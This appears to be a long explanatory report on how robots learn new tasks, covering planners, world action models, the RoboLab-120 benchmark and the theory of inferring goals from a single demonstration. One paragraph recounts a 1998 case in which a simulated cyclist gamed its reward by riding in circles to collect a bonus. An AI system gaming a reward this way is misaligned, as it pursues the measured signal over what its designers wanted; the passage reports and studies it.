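Pr(success) = Pr(reaches the right object or place) × Pr(success, once it is there)

A policy that reaches the right object in half of its attempts and completes four fifths of those succeeds 40% of the time. Perfect grasping would raise that only to 50%, while perfect targeting would raise it to 80%. One group built a program that steers the gripper to a suitable position near the correct object and then returns control to the unchanged policy. The group measured increases in success on changed tasks of up to 56.8 percentage points in simulation and 75.0 on a real arm. The policies evidently could still make the movements but made them in the wrong place. The program can't help with a movement the policy never learned, because it takes its target positions from the policy's training demonstrations.

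### Planners

A planner decides only what to do next and leaves the movement to another model. *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version. The vision-language model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 plans, and the vision-language-action model Gemini Robotics 1.5 moves the robot.

Parada's main example is a request to sort objects into compost, recycling and rubbish according to local rules. The planner looks up the rules with Google Search, so they don't need to be in any robot recording. It identifies the objects in front of the robot and works out which bin each belongs in. It then passes the steps to the second model one at a time, in ordinary language, and estimates whether each has succeeded.

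In the sorting task, the robot recombines skills it already has. The rules and the order of the steps may be new to it, but it already knows how to pick up a bottle and drop it into a bin. A planner can also work around a missing skill if known movements lead to the same result, for instance by tipping a box over when the robot cannot lift out its contents. If untying is the only way to do the task and the second model cannot do it, the robot will fail even though the plan includes the step "untie the shoelace".

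Parada also reports that tasks trained only on ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot, worked on the humanoid Apollo and on a pair of Franka arms. Only the robot is new in these cases, although its joints move differently from those in the recordings. The announcement gives no success rate for the transfer. Its benchmark results are for the planner, which DeepMind tested on 15 sets of questions about images and video, including some that required pointing at the right thing. Good answers to these questions show that the model understands a scene, but not that the robot can complete the task.

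Other developers divide the work between language model and controller differently. Anthropic gave several language models different levels of control over a robotic arm, a four-legged robot and other machines. At the lowest level, the model set the force of each motor. At higher levels, it wrote a control program, trained a controller, or gave general directions to a pretrained policy. When the model directs a pretrained policy, the range of movements again depends on that policy. At the lower levels, the model can specify a movement that nobody recorded, but it also has to get the physics right.

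### World action models

World action models are meant to supply the motion that still images and text lack. According to NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, they start from a network pretrained to model how scenes change over time, often a video generator, where a vision-language-action model starts from one trained to produce language. The developers then adapt the network to output robot movements as well. The reasoning behind this becomes clearer if we split the prediction in two:

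p(V, A | o, ℓ) = p(V | o, ℓ) · p(A | V, o, ℓ)

V is the future video and A is the sequence of movements. The first factor describes what should happen, such as the ends of a shoelace coming apart. The model can learn this from videos of people, even though they contain no motor commands. The second factor describes which movements of this robot would produce that video. The model can learn this from recordings of the robot doing quite different tasks, because the link between a joint's motion and the resulting image depends mostly on the robot's body. If the model has learned both factors well enough, the robot might therefore untie a shoelace even though none of its training recordings show a robot untying one.

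DreamZero, a system from Ye and colleagues at NVIDIA, learns video and movement together in one network, using varied recordings instead of many repetitions of each task. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* reports that in NVIDIA's own tests on real robots, DreamZero generalised to new tasks and environments more than twice as well as the best vision-language-action models. That figure combines new tasks with new environments, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the gain came from new movements.

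Some of the DreamZero team went on to found Dream Labs. *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) introduced the company's first model, Dream-1, in October. The founders had been surprised that DreamZero could attempt new tasks on an unfamiliar robot with 30 minutes of recordings from it. Dream-1 is supposed to need no recordings from the new robot. Customers connect a robot over the internet and pay from $3 an hour.

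Dream Labs limits the claim to robots with two arms and parallel grippers, which have two flat fingers that close towards each other. The company describes the results as "early signs" of generalisation to new robots. Its evidence is mostly video clips, including up to five "picked rollouts" for each of 27 simulated robots, and clips selected this way do not show how often a robot fails.

Most of the clips from outside testers, such as putting an apple on a plate or stacking cubes, appear to show learned movements recombined on an unfamiliar robot. Scooping cat litter, folding a long-sleeved shirt and pushing a straw into a bottle are more likely to involve new movements. Confirming that would require searching the training data, as Generalist AI did for its dustpan example. The company says it used no data from the robots in the clips, but the training data could still include another robot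 doing similar scooping or folding.

### An open test: RoboLab-120

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, April 2026), by researchers at NVIDIA and academic colleagues, provides a way to compare these approaches on the same tasks. Its benchmark, RoboLab-120, has 120 simulated tabletop tasks, mostly picking objects up and putting them somewhere. The original study ran each of five policies ten times per task. All five had learned from DROID, a public collection of recordings from real robot arms, and none had trained in the simulator. The scenes were therefore new to them, and so were some of the objects, since 31 of the benchmark's 99 object words do not occur in DROID's vocabulary. The movements were mostly familiar, so the test measures how well a policy recombines what it has learned.

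π0.5 came first with 28.0%. It succeeded in 65.7% of attempts at tasks that involved counting, 21.0% at tasks that depended on spatial relations, and 10.0% at tasks that depended on how an object can be used. NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6 reached 7.2%, so the company's benchmark did not flatter its own model.

Each task comes with a vague, a default and a specific instruction for the same scene and goal. With the vague wording, π0.5's success rate fell from 28.0% to 15.3%. In one example from Yang and colleagues, the robot finished in 8.9 seconds when told to "take all the bananas out of the bin" and in 20.1 seconds when told to "take the bananas out". It did not finish when told to "empty the grey bin". I have little trust in the numbers for the specific wording, though I would trust older numbers even less.

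π0.5 scored 16.8% with vague instructions, 23.3% with default ones and 25.8% with specific ones, according to an earlier version of the *RoboLab* project page quoted in Chinese notes on the paper. Yang and colleagues have since revised the first two figures.

Yang and colleagues argue that a policy that understands the task should do equally well with any wording. This is fair for the bananas if the bin holds nothing else, but less fair for a task whose default instruction is to put the red hammer and the black hammer in the left bin, and whose vague version is "Sort some of the tools". Someone given only the vague version could not know which tools or which bin the test required. Part of the drop from 28.0% to 15.3% therefore reflects missing information, and the study does not separate this from poor understanding.

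RoboLab also gives partial credit, as a score between 0 and 1. Moving an object has four milestones: grasping it, holding it over the target, releasing it, and having it end up in the right place. If a task requires moving two objects in sequence, and the robot completes the first move but only gets as far as holding the second object over the target, it scores (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75, though the attempt still counts as a failure.

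On the 17 complex tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 13.5% of attempts (23 of 170) but had an average score of 0.44, where a success scores 1. The failed attempts alone averaged 0.35. Yang and colleagues infer that policies often understand part of a task and fail in the final stages. The average could also come from a mix of attempts that nearly succeeded and attempts that achieved nothing. The difference matters to a robot's owner because a nearly finished job may need only a moment's help.

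Ten attempts are too few to judge a single task, because the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%. The totals over 1,200 attempts are much more reliable. Simulation may still differ from reality, so Yang and colleagues compared their ranking of policies with RoboArena's, which comes from separate laboratories running policies on real robots. The four policies that appeared in both rankings were in the same order, which would happen by chance about once in 24 times. That agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a policy that succeeds 28% of the time in simulation would do so equally often in a real kitchen.

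Newer systems have since overtaken π0.5. NVIDIA's staff run the experiments for the public ranking, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, which makes it an outside check on every system that NVIDIA did not build. On 13 November 2026, NVIDIA listed these results, among others:

| System | Type | All 120 tasks | 17 complex tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
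| AMP1 | Agentic language model | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| BiMind v0.5 | Vision-language-action model | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| Praxis-1 | World action model | 46.2% | 40.0% |
| Cosmic | Task-and-motion planner with pretrained models | 42.3% | 31.8% |
| π0.5 | Vision-language-action model | 28.0% | 13.5% |
| DreamZero | World action model | 25.7% | 14.1% |

AMP1's lead suggests that much of the difficulty in these tasks is in planning. "Agentic" presumably means that a language model directs the robot step by step, but the ranking doesn't list AMP1's maker or method. AMP1 also receives depth measurements, which π0.5 does not. Because the tasks are public, a developer could also have tuned a system to them. NVIDIA has paused new submissions while it revises the process.

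Cosmic also supports the view that a robot can do well without learning the whole movement from recordings when grasping, carrying and releasing are enough. Task-and-motion planning, an older technique, uses software to work out the sequence of steps and calculate a path for each. Cosmic succeeds 50% more often than π0.5, with about a tenth as many adjustable numbers.

DreamZero's twofold advantage over vision-language-action models does not appear on this benchmark, but most of the movements tested are familiar, so a system has little chance to benefit from producing new ones. A test of new movements would need tasks like untying a shoelace. DreamZero did slightly better than π0.5 on tasks that involve stacking, turning or using objects (26.4% against 21.8%) and worse on those that depend on recognising colour, size or kind (17.5% against 23.8%). One would expect this pattern if models learn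 motion from video and names from captioned images, but DreamZero's lead on the first group of tasks is only ten attempts out of 220.

### What an instruction leaves open

The instruction "Put the mug on the shelf" defines a set G of acceptable end states, and any movement that finishes in G satisfies it. The robot could carry the mug upright or upside down, slowly or fast, around the owner's laptop or over it. A demonstration shows one complete movement, including the route and speed, but that movement is consistent with many different sets G, since the owner may have wanted the mug on that shelf, on any shelf, or simply off the table.

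NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* describes a robot that was told to put all plastic bottles in a bin. It put in all the bottles, but also an orange. RoboLab counted the attempt as a success because every bottle was in the bin and the instruction didn't mention the orange. Most owners would call binning the orange a mistake, but few would think to rule it out beforehand.

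Verbal instructions can also leave the goal unclear. When asked to sort laundry by colour, Gemini Robotics 1.5 interpreted this as putting white clothes in the white bin and everything else in the black one. Someone who wanted the reds kept apart could have given the same instruction. A video of the owner sorting would have shown where the reds go, which may partly explain why Skild AI's policy did much better on unseen tasks with a video than with words.

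When an instruction doesn't specify how to do a task, the robot's behaviour depends on the type of system controlling it. A vision-language-action model tends to move as the operators in its robot recordings moved. In a planner, a language model orders the steps according to its estimate of how people usually do such tasks. A world action model may reproduce whatever usually happens next in similar videos. Given the same instruction, one robot could therefore move a mug around a laptop while another lifts it over.

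The owner can add conditions to the instruction, but NVIDIA found that too much detail sometimes also lowered success. A condition that forbids the route over the laptop may therefore make the robot less likely to get the mug onto the shelf.

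## Why does one demonstration not settle what the robot should do?

A demonstration eliminates the tasks that it does not fit. If the owner moves a red mug from the table to the shelf, the robot can discard "empty the dishwasher". It cannot discard "shelve the red mug", "shelve any mug" or "shelve anything on the table", because the recording shows a correct way to do each of them. If H is the set of tasks the owner might have in mind and D is the demonstration, the tasks that remain are

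H_D = {h in H : D is a correct way to do h}

Watching the recording again, or filming the demonstration with a better camera, leaves all three shelving tasks in H_D. The choice among them has to depend on something outside the demonstration.

### Counting the possible tasks

Bensch and Hellström, in *On Ambiguity in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, measure ambiguity as the number of tasks still possible after a demonstration. In their example, a room contains balls and cubes in red, blue and green. A teacher steers a robot by remote control to a green ball and closes the gripper. Even a person with perfect eyesight couldn't be certain whether the teacher wants the robot to grip green balls, balls of any colour, green objects of any shape, or any object at all.

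Balls and cubes in red, green and blue make six kinds of object. If a task can be to grip any non-empty selection of these kinds, there are 2⁶ − 1 = 63 possible tasks. A demonstration of gripping a green ball eliminates every task that leaves out green balls, so 32 remain. Suppose the teacher wants balls of any colour and then demonstrates with a red ball and a blue one. Each demonstration halves the number, so 8 tasks remain. These all include every kind of ball and differ only in which cubes they include. Further demonstrations with balls eliminate nothing, because gripping a ball is correct under all eight.

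Correct demonstrations rule out tasks that are too narrow but never those that are too broad. Bensch and Hellström give the example of a robot that can distinguish 100 colours and a teacher who wants it to grip only green balls. However many green balls the teacher grips, the demonstrations do not rule out gripping balls of the other 99 colours as well.

The number of possible tasks also grows quickly with the number of properties the robot can perceive. Adding another property with four values, such as size, makes 24 kinds of object and 16,777,215 possible tasks. A robot with richer sensors can therefore misread the same demonstration in more ways. Older robots avoided much of this problem because engineers gave them only the sensors their one task required, but a robot that has to learn many tasks cannot be limited in this way.

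Restriction bias, one of the two kinds of bias that Bensch and Hellström discuss, reduces the ambiguity by excluding some tasks in advance. For instance, the designer could require every task either to name one value of a property or to ignore that property. This leaves 12 possible tasks instead of 63, and a demonstration with a green ball reduces them to the four readings above. A second demonstration with a red ball leaves "any ball" and "any object". But this restriction also prevents the robot from representing "green or blue balls". Under a stricter rule, every task must name one shape and one colour. One demonstration then identifies the task, but nobody can teach the robot to ignore colour.

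A preference bias keeps all the tasks but ranks them, for example by putting the simplest one that fits the demonstration first. Neural networks have both restriction and preference biases, although no one writes them down. The early networks that could only tell block towers apart had a restriction bias. A model pretrained on half a million hours of ordinary work probably has a preference bias towards the tasks that people do most often.

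### How the prior decides

Bayes' rule expresses a preference between tasks in numbers. Suppose there are six objects on the table, three of them mugs, and only one of the mugs is red. The teacher puts the red mug on the shelf. The probability of each reading h after the demonstration D (its posterior) is

P(h | D) = P(D | h) P(h) / Σ P(D | h′) P(h′)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of reading h before the demonstration. P(D | h) is the probability that the teacher would have given this demonstration if h were the task. The sum runs over all readings h′.

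To calculate P(D | h), we have to assume something about how the teacher chooses. We assume that she picks at random among the objects that fit her task. If she means "the red mug", she always picks it. If she means "any mug", she picks the red one a third of the time, and if she means "any object", a sixth of the time. With equal priors, the posteriors are proportional to 1, 1/3 and 1/6.

| Reading | Objects that fit | Equal priors: after the red mug | Equal priors: after the red and the blue mug | Priors 0.1, 0.1, 0.8: after the red mug |
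|---|---|---|---|---|
| The red mug | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Any mug | 3 | 0.22 | 0.8 | 0.125 |
| Any object | 6 | 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Counting alone did not rule out any of the three readings. Bayes' rule favours the narrowest, because a teacher who would accept any of the six objects is unlikely to pick the red mug. The teacher then puts the red mug back on the table, so all six objects are available again, and shelves a blue mug. This eliminates "the red mug". The probability of the two demonstrations together is 1/9 if any mug will do and 1/36 if any object will do, which gives "any mug" a posterior of 0.8.

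The last column uses a different prior. A robot whose training data mostly showed people clearing tables might give "any object" a prior of 0.8. After the same demonstration with the red mug, "any object" is still the most probable interpretation, at 0.5, so the two robots would act differently.

More demonstrations can overcome the prior, but slowly. Each time the teacher shelves a mug, the odds of "any mug" against "any object" double. For the second robot those odds start at 1 to 8, so the two readings are equally likely after three demonstrations, and "any mug" becomes more likely after the fourth. A teacher who demonstrates the task only once gets the reading that had the higher prior probability.

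How much the demonstration reveals also depends on how the teacher chose the object, which the recording doesn't show. If she took the nearest object that fits, and the red mug was the nearest of the six, all three readings predict the red mug with certainty, so the demonstration leaves their probabilities unchanged. If she deliberately picked a telling example, the demonstration provides more information than the table assumes.

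The calculation also depends on which readings are on the list. The teacher may have moved the red mug because it stood too close to the edge, or because it belongs to her daughter, but the list includes neither reading. Leaving them out amounts to giving them a prior probability of zero, which no number of demonstrations can raise.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The three readings differ only in which objects they cover. A robot also needs information about how much a quick route is worth, how bad a spill would be and when to stop. Researchers usually describe this with a reward function, which gives a number to each state or step. The best policy is the one that gives the highest total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from someone's behaviour. If it succeeds, the robot can work out new movements for a new kitchen instead of repeating the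 old ones.

Most systems that now learn from one demonstration predict movements directly, without first inferring a reward. The theorems about inverse reinforcement learning still matter for these systems, because the theorems describe how much information a person's behaviour contains about their aims. A network that predicts movements has only that information, plus whatever its training and design add.

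The theorems use a standard model called a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition. If a₁ stands for the action that the demonstrator takes, a reward R fits exactly when, for every state i and every other action a,

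(P_{a₁}(i) − P_a(i)) (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹ R ≥ 0

P_a(i) lists the probability of each next state after action a in state i. The matrix P_{a₁} contains the same probabilities for the demonstrator's own action in every state, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse adds up the discounted future visits to each state if the demonstrator carries on as usual. The left side therefore measures how much expected reward the demonstrator would lose by taking action a once instead of its usual action. A reward function fits the demonstration if no such departure would increase the demonstrator's expected reward.

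The condition assumes a finite number of states and actions, a reward that depends only on the state, and a demonstrator who acts optimally. Even if the robot knows the complete policy and all the probabilities, more than one reward fits the policy. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every action equally good. Komanduru and Honorio show that if one reward makes the demonstrated policy strictly better than the alternatives, infinitely many do, even counting multiples of the same reward as one.

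If the mug can only be on the table or on the shelf, and the owner always moves it to the shelf, the condition reduces to R(shelf) ≥ R(table). This fits both an owner who likes to see mugs on the shelf, with R(shelf) = 1 and R(table) = 0, and one who dislikes clutter on the table, with R(shelf) = 0 and R(table) = −1. To choose among such rewards, Ng and Russell suggested heuristics that bias the choice towards a reward under which the observed policy beats other policies by as much as possible.

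A year earlier, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, had described a whole family of changes to a reward that leave the best policy as it was. Take any function Φ that gives a number, called a potential, to each state. Then add the discounted difference in potential to the reward for every step from state s to state s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

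Klassen (2016) gives the proof in lecture slides on the paper. The change lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action is still the best.

Suppose the reward is −1 for lifting the mug and 10 for placing it on the shelf, and γ is 1 for simplicity. If Φ is 3 while the mug is in the gripper and 0 otherwise, the reward for lifting becomes 2 and the reward for placing becomes 7, so the total is still 9. The reward for lowering the mug back onto the table falls from −1 to −4, so the robot can't gain reward by repeatedly lifting and lowering it. Someone who likes picking things up but dislikes letting go of them would therefore give the same demonstrations as someone who dislikes lifting.

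The 1999 paper also proves that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, any other kind of change to it can alter the best policy unless we assume more about the environment. Klassen's slides quote a case from 1998 in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, collecting the bonus on each lap.

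Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what different kinds of data cannot determine about a reward function. They assumed unlimited data, so their results give the most that any algorithm could learn. An optimal demonstrator reveals which actions are best in each state but not by how much. A demonstrator who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more, provided that worse mistakes are rarer in a known way, because the frequency of each mistake then shows how much it matters. Even then, two kinds of change to the reward function would leave the demonstrations the same. One is the potential-based change above, and the other shifts reward between the possible outcomes of a single action while keeping the average the same.

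Recordings of an optimal demonstrator also cover only the states that the demonstrator visits. Skalse and colleagues prove that the reward in other states is almost unconstrained, since it only has to be low enough that no detour into them would have increased the total reward. From a recording of a mug travelling safely to the shelf, we can infer that the owner didn't prefer to smash it on the way, but not whether a smashed mug would be a nuisance or a disaster.

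These proofs require a finite, fully observable environment and a demonstrator who behaves exactly as the algorithm assumes. Neither condition holds in a kitchen, and one demonstration provides far less than unlimited data. In practice, the robot is therefore in a worse position than the theorems describe, unless it has other information.

### Mistake or preference?

Suppose the teacher knocks the mug against the edge of the shelf before setting it down. A robot that assumes she acts optimally must find a reward function under which knocking the mug was the best thing to do. To treat the knock as a mistake instead, the robot needs some model of how people make mistakes.

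*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person using a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour, including all the person's mistakes and biases. The robot observes the policy π = p(R) and has to infer both R and p from it.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. The proof takes one line, because we can choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward. So if we assume nothing about the planner, behaviour doesn't constrain the reward at all. The theorem supposes the robot already knows the person's complete policy and the environment, so further demonstrations wouldn't help. Watching the person in more environments might not resolve the problem either.

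Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation, the usual remedy when too many fit, doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and they construct three absurd explanations that fit any behaviour. In the mug example, the teacher might want nothing and shelve mugs out of blind habit. She might value each movement for its own sake and not care where the mug ends up. Or she might dislike every movement she makes and always choose the one she dislikes most. A short program can build each of these explanations from the policy, so all three are close to the simplest possible.

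Choosing the simplest explanation also fails to distinguish a reward from its opposite. A teacher who puts a mug on the shelf could want it there and be competent, or want it anywhere else and be perfectly incompetent. These explanations are almost equally simple, because inserting two minus signs turns a program for one into a program for the other.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these two results for any programming language in which a few basic operations, such as inserting a minus sign, are short to write. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, on the grounds that it has to contain many facts about human bias. If the conjecture is false, preferring the simplest explanation might still rule out blind habit, but it would not distinguish the sensible explanation from its mirror image.

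Engineers are unlikely to build a robot on the assumption that its owner is completely incompetent, so the theorem matters more for small details like the knock against the shelf. Whether a robot copies the knock depends on assumptions about human error that come from its developers or its training data, and the recording can't show whether those assumptions are right.

### When the ambiguity does no harm

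The main reply to this is that a robot often doesn't need to know the true reward. Skalse and colleagues make the point themselves, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats it. If every reward that fits the data leads to the same behaviour where the robot will work, the robot can use any of them. For example, it can shelve mugs correctly in an unchanged kitchen without knowing whether its owner likes a full shelf or dislikes a cluttered table.

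I find this reply convincing for a fixed environment, but people mostly want one-shot learning for scenes that differ from the demonstration. Suppose the mug can also go in the sink, and the robot is considering two rewards:

| Reading | Shelf | Sink | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the table, preferably onto the shelf | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Keep the mug clean, preferably on the shelf | 10 | −6 | 0 |

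As long as there is room on the shelf, a robot following either reward puts the mug there, so no number of demonstrations would distinguish the two rewards. When the shelf is full, a robot following the first reward puts the mug in the sink, while one following the second leaves it on the table. The owner never had to choose between sink and table, so her behaviour contains no information about that choice.

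Some ambiguity remains harmless when the environment changes. Two rewards that differ only by a potential-based term still make the same actions optimal in the new environment, provided that the discount factor stays the same. Shifting reward between outcomes is more dangerous. For example, the arm might get a dry mug safely to the shelf 90% of the time and drop it 10% of the time. The owner's true reward is 10 for a shelved mug and −50 for a broken one. Carrying the mug is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4 on average, and leaving it in place is worth 0, so the robot should carry it. A false reward of 4 for either outcome has the same average, so it fits all the same behaviour.

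If the mug is wet, the arm drops it half the time. Under the true reward, carrying it is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−50) = −20, so the robot should leave it alone. Under the false reward, carrying it is still worth 4. Another reward, which gives −20 for shelving the mug and 220 for breaking it, also averages 4 with dry mugs but averages 100 with wet ones.

Skalse and colleagues prove the general version. If the probabilities of an action's outcomes differ between the old environment and the new one, some reward fits all the old behaviour and gives that action any chosen average value in the new environment. The theorem holds in this strong form only if rewards may depend on the outcome of an action as well as on the action itself. It covers optimal demonstrators and those who make mistakes in the regular way described above. The data are therefore compatible with a reward of 220 for broken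 mugs. Nobody expects a learning algorithm to arrive at that reward, but only the algorithm's own bias prevents it.

The robot still has to do something with the wet mug or the full shelf. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing methods into three groups. Some pick any reward that fits the demonstration and act on it, which works if they happen to pick the right one. Others choose the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad, and the rest choose the action that does best on average.

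For the full shelf, suppose the robot gives "clear the table" a probability of two thirds and "keep the mug clean" one third. The sink then has an average value of 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × (−6) ≈ 0.67, slightly better than the table's 0, so a robot that picks the higher average uses the sink. A cautious robot picks the option with the smaller worst-case loss. The sink could turn out 6 worse than the table, and the table only 4 worse than the sink, so the cautious robot leaves the mug on the table. Both robots interpret the demonstration the same way and differ only in the rule they use when they are unsure.

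Lazzati and Metelli show that even the common choice of treating all rewards as equally likely favours some readings over others, because it makes some policies more likely. For example, suppose the robot can leave a mug on the table or lift it and put it in one of three places, and each of the four end states is given a value drawn at random from the same range. Each has a one in four chance of being the best, so lifting the mug is the right first move three times out of four, before anyone has demonstrated anything.

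Lazzati and Metelli propose priors that give equal probability to every policy the expert might demonstrate, and they tested the resulting method in numerical simulations. These priors remove the bias the researchers identified, but most owners wouldn't choose a prior that treats putting mugs on shelves and throwing them on the floor as equally likely.

Varied demonstrations are a better remedy where people can get them. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant. Their proof requires that the reward stays the same throughout and that the demonstrator follows a particular model, valuing some randomness in their actions as well as the reward. In the kitchen, one demonstration with a full shelf would reveal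 more about the sink than a hundred with an empty shelf. But this does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann, who allow for a demonstrator whose mistakes follow no known model.

### Priors that people share

People often learn from a single demonstration, which suggests that the theorems leave out something important. Chang and Gupta (2023) point out in *One-shot Visual Imitation via Attributed Waypoints and Demonstration Augmentation* that a video of someone moving an object doesn't settle whether the task was to move the object or just to move the hand through those positions. People who watch such a video still reliably do the right thing.

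Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people routinely judge what others want and where they have slipped up, and often agree with each other. Since the theorem applies to people as well, people must share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. A robot that had them could understand a short demonstration for the same reason a house guest can.

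Pretrained models may well acquire some of these assumptions, because their training data contain more than behaviour. The data also reflect someone's decisions about which recordings show the same task, or include a written description of each. Chang and Gupta observe that when a model is trained on demonstrations paired with robot recordings, the pairing defines what a task is. If developers pair a video of a red mug with a recording of a blue one, they teach the model that colour doesn't matter. The pairing is a human judgement about what the demonstrator wanted, which is the kind of extra information the theorem requires.

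The success rates of current robots also suggest that their priors are useful. HOST's developers report that one video more than tripled its success rate on new tasks. With three visible properties and millions of possible tasks, no robot could do that by elimination alone. But the developers decided what counted as success, and they presumably chose the interpretation of the demonstration that most people would choose. Their tests are therefore much better evidence that a robot gets the usual interpretation right than that it could follow an unusual one.

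A learned prior can also override the demonstration. In simulated tests by Chang and Gupta, an earlier system had learned during training to close a window. After a demonstration of someone opening the window, it tried to close it, although the window was already closed. Experiments are needed to determine how newer robots interpret such demonstrations.

People don't share all of their assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which American and Indian observers gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and other work in which people's stated values changed with the order of the questions. Most households would probably agree that a mug should stand upright, but I expect much less agreement on whether the good mugs belong with the others.

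Suppose the red mug is a keepsake, and the owner wants only that mug on the shelf. The robot's training suggests that people rarely want this, so the robot gives "the red mug" a prior of 0.01 and splits the rest equally between "any mug" and "any object". After one demonstration, the probability of the correct reading is about 4%. The owner would have to put the same mug on the shelf four times in total, with all six objects on the table each time, before that probability passed 50%. If she had wanted the mugs put away as usual, a spoken instruction might have been enough. A demonstration is most useful when the owner wants something unusual, but a prior based on what people usually want is also most likely to mislead the robot in those cases.

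## Does the robot copy the movement or pursue the goal?

Suppose a robot has watched a video of its owner putting a red mug on the shelf. It can repeat the movement, find its own way to the same result, or ignore the video and do whatever people in its training data usually did with mugs. In an unchanged kitchen, all three may end with the mug on the shelf, so a successful attempt does not show which one the robot did. As a basic test, Huang and colleagues propose changing the demonstration, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the behaviour changes to match. Researchers can also keep the demonstration and change the scene to see what the robot retains when it cannot repeat the movement.

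### Swapping the demonstration

Ren and colleagues first tried this swap on their system, Any2Act, without moving a robot. They took two-second stretches from recordings of six tasks, gave the policy the images from those moments, and compared the joint angles it predicted with the recorded ones. With a demonstration of the same task, the predicted arm joint angles were off by an average of 0.034 radians (about 1.9°). With a demonstration of one of the other five tasks, the error rose by 59% to 0.054 radians (about 3.1°).

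The effect varied by task. The wrong demonstration raised the error from 0.025 to 0.067 radians for putting a lid on a pot, but only from 0.023 to 0.030 for throwing rubbish into a bin. Several of the other tasks also involve picking things up and dropping them into a container, so their demonstrations probably showed much the same movement as the bin task.

Each task had five demonstrations, and Any2Act's average error stayed between 0.032 and 0.036 radians whichever one it received. If it simply repeated the recorded joint angles, its error should have been lower when the objects in the demonstration were placed much as they were in the robot's own scene. The narrow range suggests that it adapts the movement to the scene.

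The group then ran the test on a real robot. In each attempt, the robot received a verbal instruction and a demonstration that either matched it or conflicted with it, for example by showing a different object or a different order of steps. The robot made 50 attempts at each task with each kind of demonstration.

| Instructed task | Success, matching demonstration | Success, conflicting demonstration | Instructed order kept, matching | Instructed order kept, conflicting |
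|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a tissue box | 78% | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Pick up a canister of crisps | 66% | 42% | 100% | 80% |
| Put an apple, a pumpkin and a gourd in a pot | 86% | 24% | 96% | 14% |
| Put a vase and a cup in a storage box | 74% | 40% | 100% | 32% |
| Move books into a box | 52% | 8% | 90% | 22% |
| Pour water | 48% | 14% | 92% | 12% |
| Average | 67.3% | 23.7% | 96.3% | 43.3% |

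Ren and colleagues conclude that the policy executes what the demonstration shows, and not only what the instruction or the scene suggests. The results show that the video can override the instruction. They are weaker evidence that the robot carried out the task in the video, because the success rates count only the instructed task. In a failed attempt, the robot may have done what the video showed, or it may have done neither task properly. The order of steps is more informative. With the vase and the cup, for instance, the robot kept the instructed order in every attempt with a matching video, but in only 32% of attempts with a conflicting one.

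A conflicting demonstration may be worse than none. With one, Any2Act poured water successfully in 14% of attempts, while a version fine-tuned on 20 recordings of each task and given only verbal instructions succeeded in 55%. The two results come from different experiments and are not strictly comparable, since pouring with a correct demonstration succeeded 69% of the time in the main evaluation and 48% in this one. But the 41-point gap is much larger than that 21-point difference. An owner who accidentally selects the wrong video can't count on the spoken instruction to correct the mistake.

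### When the movement is the task

Swapping whole tasks shows that the demonstration matters, but it doesn't show which details of the demonstration the robot uses. Drawing is a better test because the drawn line records the movement. Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026), in *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, tested this with their own system, Behavior Prompting Policy (BPP). BPP keeps its weights fixed and takes as input one recording of camera images, robot positions and movements.

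In simulation, BPP trained on 2,000 computer-generated drawings, with five recordings of each. It then received a single recording of a person making a new drawing, and the board was turned to a different angle. Across 50 new drawings, BPP's error was 80.7% lower than that of a similar policy that received only a picture of the finished drawing. On a real arm holding a marker, its error was 47.9% lower across six new drawings.

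Because the board had turned, to succeed BPP had to keep the shape of the path relative to the board rather than repeat the recorded coordinates. The drawings got worse when the researchers removed the recorded movements from the demonstration and left only the images, and also when the demonstration contained fewer than one image per second.

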